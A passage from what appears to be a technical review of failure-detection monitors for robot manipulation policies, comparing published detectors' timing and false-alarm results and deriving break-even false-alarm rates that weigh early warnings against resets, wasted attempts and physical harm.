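ActProbe also did badly in Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison, where its area on LIBERO-X was between 11.9 and 22.7, roughly the level of random alarms or below. The kind of failure is a likelier reason than poor generalization, which can't be the main one because ActProbe did no better on familiar LIBERO-X tasks than on new ones. ActProbe relies on the size and agreement of the planned movements, which can look normal when a robot chooses the wrong object or destination, as it did in about half of LIBERO-X failures. Podolinsky and colleagues may also have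 made a mistake when they reimplemented ActProbe, although they followed the training recipe in its published code.

FailureSpot had no public code, so Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, which makes its results harder to interpret. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, their version scored 36.2 for π0.5 and 44.7 for GR00T, both within the range of the two SAFE monitors. On new LIBERO-X tasks, combinations and skills, it scored between 19.6 and 26.2.

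The rebuilt version may differ from the original and ran with different policies. The two papers also score alarms before a mistake in opposite ways, as described earlier, so a low area under the curve doesn't contradict FailureSpot's finding that it separates failing steps from normal ones well.

Results for STAC depend heavily on the policy. In *SAFE*, STAC's AUROC on new LIBERO-10 tasks was 0.85 with π0-FAST, higher than any other monitor's, but 0.48 with π0, slightly worse than guessing. Seligmann and colleagues found a similar difference on LIBERO-Plus, where STAC's area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. The number of sampled plans can also matter. Podolinsky and colleagues used ten per call, as did *SAFE*, while Seligmann and colleagues used 32, which they describe as roughly the smallest number in the original experiments. A team with a new policy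 should therefore test a monitor on that policy instead of relying on the monitor's published average.

### False alarms at the stated setting

Seligmann and colleagues set a threshold for each of VLA-FAIL's two scores at α = 0.05, using 20 successful rollouts per real task. Either score can trigger an alarm, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most about 10%. On the real tasks, the measured false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 33%, and VLA-FAIL caught 33% to 100% of failures. On LIBERO-Plus, the reported accuracy and recall imply false-alarm rates of about 6% to 14%.

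Some of the real-robot rates rest on very few successes. On a stacking task with X-VLA, STAC never raised an alarm and was right in 2% of the test attempts, so only about 2% of them succeeded. Seligmann and colleagues ran roughly 80 attempts per task and set aside 20 successes for calibration, which leaves about 60 test attempts, of which about one succeeded, so VLA-FAIL's 0% false-alarm rate on this task is almost meaningless. The detailed results for the cups task are identical for both policies, probably because of a copying error.

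The range of false-alarm rates that a summary score covers matters as much as the rate at any one threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues average over rates up to 40%, many of which would be too high in practice. The next table shows VLA-TuG's results on new LIBERO-X tasks with a constant conformal threshold, averaged over 14 runs.

| Target false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures with an alarm at or before onset |
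|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 15% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| 20% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 84.9% |

A team that can accept false alarms in about one in six successful runs would get a timely alarm in roughly a third of failures. Such a team should read the early detection rate off the published curve at that false-alarm rate instead of relying on the area under it.

The combined measure of accuracy and alarm time in *ActProbe* includes even less practical settings, with α as high as 0.95. At that level, the conformal bound allows false alarms in up to 95% of successful attempts.

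### Evidence from real robots

*ActProbe* reports the most correct decisions in a small real-robot test, but the result is weak. A humanoid robot made 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe, trained only in simulation, classified 11 of them correctly, compared with five for SAFE-MLP and one for a simpler version of STAC. A classification was correct if the monitor raised an alarm at any time in a failure or raised none in a success. Always raising an alarm would have been correct for every failure, and never raising one would have been correct for every success, so one of these two useless rules would have classified at least 12 attempts correctly.

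Seligmann and colleagues provide much more real-robot data, with about 80 attempts for each combination of six tasks and two policies. VLA-FAIL was usually among the three best monitors, and it added only 1–3 milliseconds to each policy call. Its rivals needed 32 samples per call and were too slow to run live, so the team tested them on recordings. But the team had trained the policies on the same tasks, and one of VLA-FAIL's two scores uses that training data as its reference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a new task.

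Podolinsky and colleagues tested new tasks on a real arm, holding out one of eight tabletop tasks at a time. Of their 399 rollouts, 254 failed. The best area on new tasks was 25.8, not far above the value of about 20 for random alarms. They did not save the action chunks that STAC, ActProbe and FailureSpot need, so the comparison on real onset labels leaves out all three.

### Questions to ask of a timing claim

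1. What counted as the onset of failure? The paper should state its rule and compare each alarm with the onset in the same rollout.
2. How many successful test rollouts had a false alarm? The measured rate matters more than α, and it needs the number of successes beside it.
3. What happened to missed failures? They should count as late or as lasting until the time limit, not drop out of the average.
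4. Which tasks were new to the monitor? New attempts at familiar tasks are a much easier test. If several runs share the same held-out tasks, their spread understates the uncertainty.
5. How many real attempts were there, and how did they end? With the number of failures and successes, a reader can check whether always or never raising an alarm would have done as well.
6. Who ran and tuned the rival monitors? Podolinsky and colleagues tried every configuration of each rival and chose among them on validation data, which is a fair procedure. But they gave the SAFE monitors averaged features from a middle layer of the policy, whereas *SAFE* takes its features from the last layer. *ActProbe* ran the SAFE monitors with their default settings. Seligmann and colleagues tuned one of their own scores on the cups task and on one part of LIBERO-Plus, and both also appear in their results. They ran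 one rival with 32 samples per call, although its original version used 512.

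## How many false alarms an early warning is worth

A monitor's published curve shows which combinations of early alarms and false alarms are possible. To choose among them, a team has to weigh the benefit of early alarms against the harm of false ones. An early alarm saves time on a failing attempt and may prevent damage, while a false alarm spoils or delays an attempt that would have succeeded. The best threshold therefore depends on the policy and the response to an alarm, as well as on the monitor.

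### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose RESCUE experiments looked for the last recoverable moment in failed attempts, also worked out when a monitor saves more time than it wastes. They assume that after every alarm the robot stops, the scene is reset and the task starts again. A failure needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have kept trying before reaching the time limit. A false alarm wastes a reset and an attempt that would have succeeded.

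In seconds of robot time, the average saving per attempt is

p × d × (T_f − t_d)

and the average loss per attempt is

(1 − p) × f × (R + C + t_fa − T_s).

The break-even false-alarm rate f* is the value of f that makes the two equal:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d (T_f − t_d) / (R + C + t_fa − T_s)

The symbols are:

- p: the share of attempts that fail without a monitor
- d: the share of failures in which the monitor raises an alarm
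- T_f: the average length of those failures if nobody stops them
- t_d: the average alarm time in those failures
- f: the false-alarm rate
- R: the cost of a reset, expressed in seconds of robot time
- C: the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor
- t_fa: the average time of a false alarm
- T_s: the average time the interrupted successes would have taken

C includes the failed attempts before each success. There are p/(1 − p) of these on average, so C = T_s + [p/(1 − p)] × (T_f + R) if the interrupted successes are of typical length. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues write the same equation in units of one reset, with each step counting as a fixed amount.

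A monitor with a false-alarm rate below f* lowers the average cost of completing a task, and one with a higher rate raises it.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its attempts. Successes take 20 seconds, failures run to a 60-second limit, and a reset counts as 100 seconds of robot time. The monitor catches 80% of failures, on average 30 seconds into an attempt, and its false alarms come 10 seconds in.

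In 1,000 attempts, the monitor stops 80 failures and saves 30 seconds on each, or 2,400 seconds. C is 20 + (0.1/0.9) × 160 = 37.8 seconds, so each false alarm adds 100 + 37.8 + 10 − 20 = 127.8 seconds. The time saved offsets about 19 false alarms among the 900 successes, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 2.1%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Break-even false-alarm rate |
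|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Alarm at 15 seconds instead of 30 | 3.1% |
| Alarm at the very start of each failure | 4.2% |
| Policy fails in 20% of attempts | 4.0% |
| Policy fails in 1% of attempts | 0.2% |
| Reset costs 50 seconds | 3.7% |
| Reset costs 10 seconds | 9.6% |

The break-even false-alarm rate depends most on how often the policy fails and how long a reset takes, both of which can vary tenfold or more between robots. Earlier alarms can at most double the break-even rate here, because the monitor already saves half of the 60 seconds lost to each failure. As a policy improves and fails less often, its monitor needs a much lower false-alarm rate to remain worth using.

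In the same example, if every correct alarm came ten seconds earlier, the robot would save another 800 seconds per 1,000 attempts. This would offset about six more false alarms, a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the false-alarm rate. A looser threshold that gains ten seconds but adds more false alarms than that is not worthwhile, unless it also catches more failures.

A monitor that just meets the break-even rate saves no time overall, so a useful monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate. In the example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 2.0% would save a net total of about 100 seconds per 1,000 attempts. A stricter threshold that caught only 60% of failures, at 40 seconds, but lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would save about 600 seconds.

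A team can find the best threshold by computing the total penalty at each candidate on validation data. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) did this for a system that acts on its own prediction when confident and otherwise defers to a fallback. When the penalty for an error was half that for deferring, the best rule was never to defer. When it was 20 times as large, the best uncertainty threshold fell from 1.0 to 0.236, so the system deferred often. The team has to set the penalties, because the method does not estimate them.

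### What RESCUE found

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied their equation to two policies on LIBERO-Plus. They valued a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. The table shows results for their monitor that counts chunks without gripper movement, again with a 5% false-alarm target.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
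| Average alarm step in failures, of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even rate, ideal detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |
| Break-even rate, this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The ideal detector, which catches every failure at the first step, has a range of break-even rates because the loss from a false alarm depends on when it comes and how long the successful run would have lasted. The paper's abstract gives 2.0–3.3%, which covers both policies, while its introduction gives only the OpenVLA-OFT range.

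The real monitor had a much lower false-alarm limit than the ideal detector and exceeded it many times over. With OpenVLA-OFT, it increased the time and resets needed per completed task by the equivalent of 0.084 resets (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), or 28%, compared with using no monitor. This result did not depend on exactly how time was converted to resets. The monitor still added the equivalent of 0.055 resets when the time for a successful attempt counted as half a reset.

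A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can also lose time. With π0.5, the monitor based on disagreement among sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, low enough for an ideal detector to save time. This monitor was still estimated to increase the time taken slightly, because it missed some failures and caught others late, and so saved less time than the ideal detector would.

The monitors did far better on conventional measures than on total cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test setting on three versions of AUROC, on AUCPDT and on whether alarms came before the last recoverable checkpoint. The monitors passed in 61 of these 75 comparisons. On total cost, none of the 15 combinations passed the test of doing better than never intervening. Passing required a confidence interval entirely on the favorable side, so this result does not mean that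 every monitor did harm. The 75 comparisons also overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

Choosing thresholds to minimize cost did not make the monitors worthwhile. In five of eight configurations, the threshold that did best on validation data produced no alarms on the test data. With OpenVLA-OFT, a rule that stopped every attempt at step 168 nearly broke even, adding 0.004 resets per task. Before installing such a monitor, a team should therefore check whether a shorter time limit would provide most of the benefit.

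There was some evidence that early warnings helped when failures were common. On the noise-weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor modeled on *SAFE* lowered the cost in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

### Cheaper responses to an alarm

These results apply to a robot that stops and starts over after an alarm. When the same alarms triggered RESCUE's recovery script instead, the added penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main policies no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

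A false alarm can do even less harm if the robot responds by retreating. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) had the arm retrace its recent motion after an alarm and then let the same policy try again, so a false alarm takes some time but need not ruin the attempt. On long simulated tasks, the small policy SmolVLA succeeded in 61.0% of attempts alone and 68.4% with retreats, even though the controller stepped in during 43% of attempts. Both versions had twice the usual step limit, which left time for a retreat.

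The length of the retreat affected which thresholds were useful. For π0.5, a strict threshold caught 80% of failures with 2.0% false alarms, and a looser one caught 96% with 6.1%. On the long tasks, the looser threshold raised the success rate by 0.8 points when each retreat lasted 50 steps, but lowered it by 1.9 points when retreats could last up to 150 steps.

Landeg and Tambe also give a simple test for responses that can turn a failure into a success. If a share F of attempts fail and a share S succeed, and the response recovers a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

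cF − bS.

On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so if false alarms turned 1% of its successes into failures, they would lose more attempts than recovering every failure would gain. Chen's forecast-based handovers recovered far more attempts than they disrupted, partly because the smaller policy failed more than 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains a result with language-model agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 to interrupt agents during tasks. The interventions lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 points on questions it usually answered correctly, but helped slightly on a benchmark where another agent failed about nine times in ten. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without interventions, to estimate how many attempts the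 interventions recover and how many they disrupt. A robotics team could do the same, although 50 attempts with a reliable policy would include very few failures.

### When a failure can cause harm

RESCUE counts only time and resets. If a failure can injure someone or break equipment, preventing that harm is part of the alarm's value and belongs in the numerator:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d (T_f − t_d) + aH] / (R + C + t_fa − T_s)

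H is the severity of one harmful event, again in seconds of robot time, and a is the share of all failures in which the alarm prevents such an event. C also rises, because every new attempt carries some risk of harm. If h is the share of failures that cause harm when there is no monitor, then C = T_s + [p/(1 − p)] × (T_f + R + hH).

Suppose one in 20 failures in the earlier example breaks something, and the monitor prevents three in five of these breakages. Then h is 0.05 and a is 0.03.

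| Cost of one breakage | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1% |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 4.5% |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 19.6% |
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 49.2% |

If each breakage counts as 10,000 seconds, preventing three breakages in 1,000 attempts is worth 30,000 seconds, while stopping failures early saves 2,400 seconds. That difference justifies a false-alarm rate that would be far too high for a task where failures do no damage.

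The break-even rate never exceeds 60% in this example, however costly the breakage, because 60% is the share of breakages that the monitor prevents. Each false alarm leads to another attempt, which could cause a breakage. Stopping 60% of attempts at random before they begin would prevent the same share of breakages.

Alarm time matters much more when the calculation includes harm, because an alarm that comes after a breakage can't prevent it. If slower alarms prevented only one breakage in five, the break-even rate at 10,000 seconds would fall from 19.6% to 7.5%. Timely alarms can be effective when a simple response is available. In simulated navigation tests in *Dual Stress* (2026), braking avoided 82 of 85 collisions that one early-warning signal had caught and a distance-based warning had missed.

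Even when failures are dangerous, a more sensitive predictor can raise too many false alarms to justify the extra detections. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained collision predictors for a simulated mobile robot and gave dangerous events more weight. One version detected 96.6% of collisions and falsely flagged 41.3% of safe moments. A more sensitive version detected 98.4% but falsely flagged 79.9%. If one moment in ten came before a collision, the second version would raise about 190 more false alarms for each extra detection. It would be worth using over the first only if a missed collision were at least 190 times as harmful as a false alarm.

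Teams that do not want to put a price on an injury can instead set a maximum acceptable rate of harm. Among the thresholds that keep harm within that limit, they can choose the one with the fewest false alarms. If no threshold does, the robot needs a better monitor or stronger physical limits.

### Separate thresholds for stalls and hazards

A single threshold works badly when some failures waste time and others cause harm. If it is set to avoid false alarms about stalls, it may miss hazards, and if it is set to catch hazards, the robot will keep abandoning attempts that were only slow. A team can avoid this by using one score for lack of progress and another for physical danger, each with its own threshold and response.

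Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a separate hazard monitor of this kind in *WAtcher*. Before the robot executes an action chunk, a model predicts what the camera would see afterwards, and a small network scores the danger. If the score is too high, the robot retreats a short way and plans again. In simulation, three rejected chunks in a row trigger a protective stop. Shan and colleagues trained the network on recorded physical events, such as unintended contacts and dropped objects, and did not count task failure alone as a hazard.

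In 400 simulated attempts, the monitor reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. It wrongly rejected about 5% of safe chunks, which gives about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent chunks. The robot would rarely finish a task if it had to reset fully after every alarm, but a short retreat let it complete tasks despite this many alarms. On a real arm, the monitor reduced hazardous events in staged tests from 43 to 6 in 60 runs, while success on ordinary tasks was almost unchanged (74.0%, compared with 75.5% without the monitor).

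In the worked example, a shorter response to each alarm would make many more false alarms acceptable. Suppose a hazard alarm triggers only a five-second pause, and the pauses prevent the same three breakages per 1,000 attempts. If each breakage takes 10,000 seconds, the time saved would equal 6,000 unnecessary pauses, or more than six in every successful attempt. For stalls, where an alarm saves only time, the threshold for a full reset should stay strict, but a looser threshold could first trigger a retreat or a new policy call.

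Stopping is sometimes unsafe. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against stopping immediately when an arm is carrying a heavy load or a moving robot has to keep its balance. In tests reported in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a humanoid's stop command failed in 797 of 16,161 episodes, or about 5%. The expected harm from stopping makes each false alarm worse, which lowers the break-even rate. A correct alarm also prevents less harm if the stop may fail.
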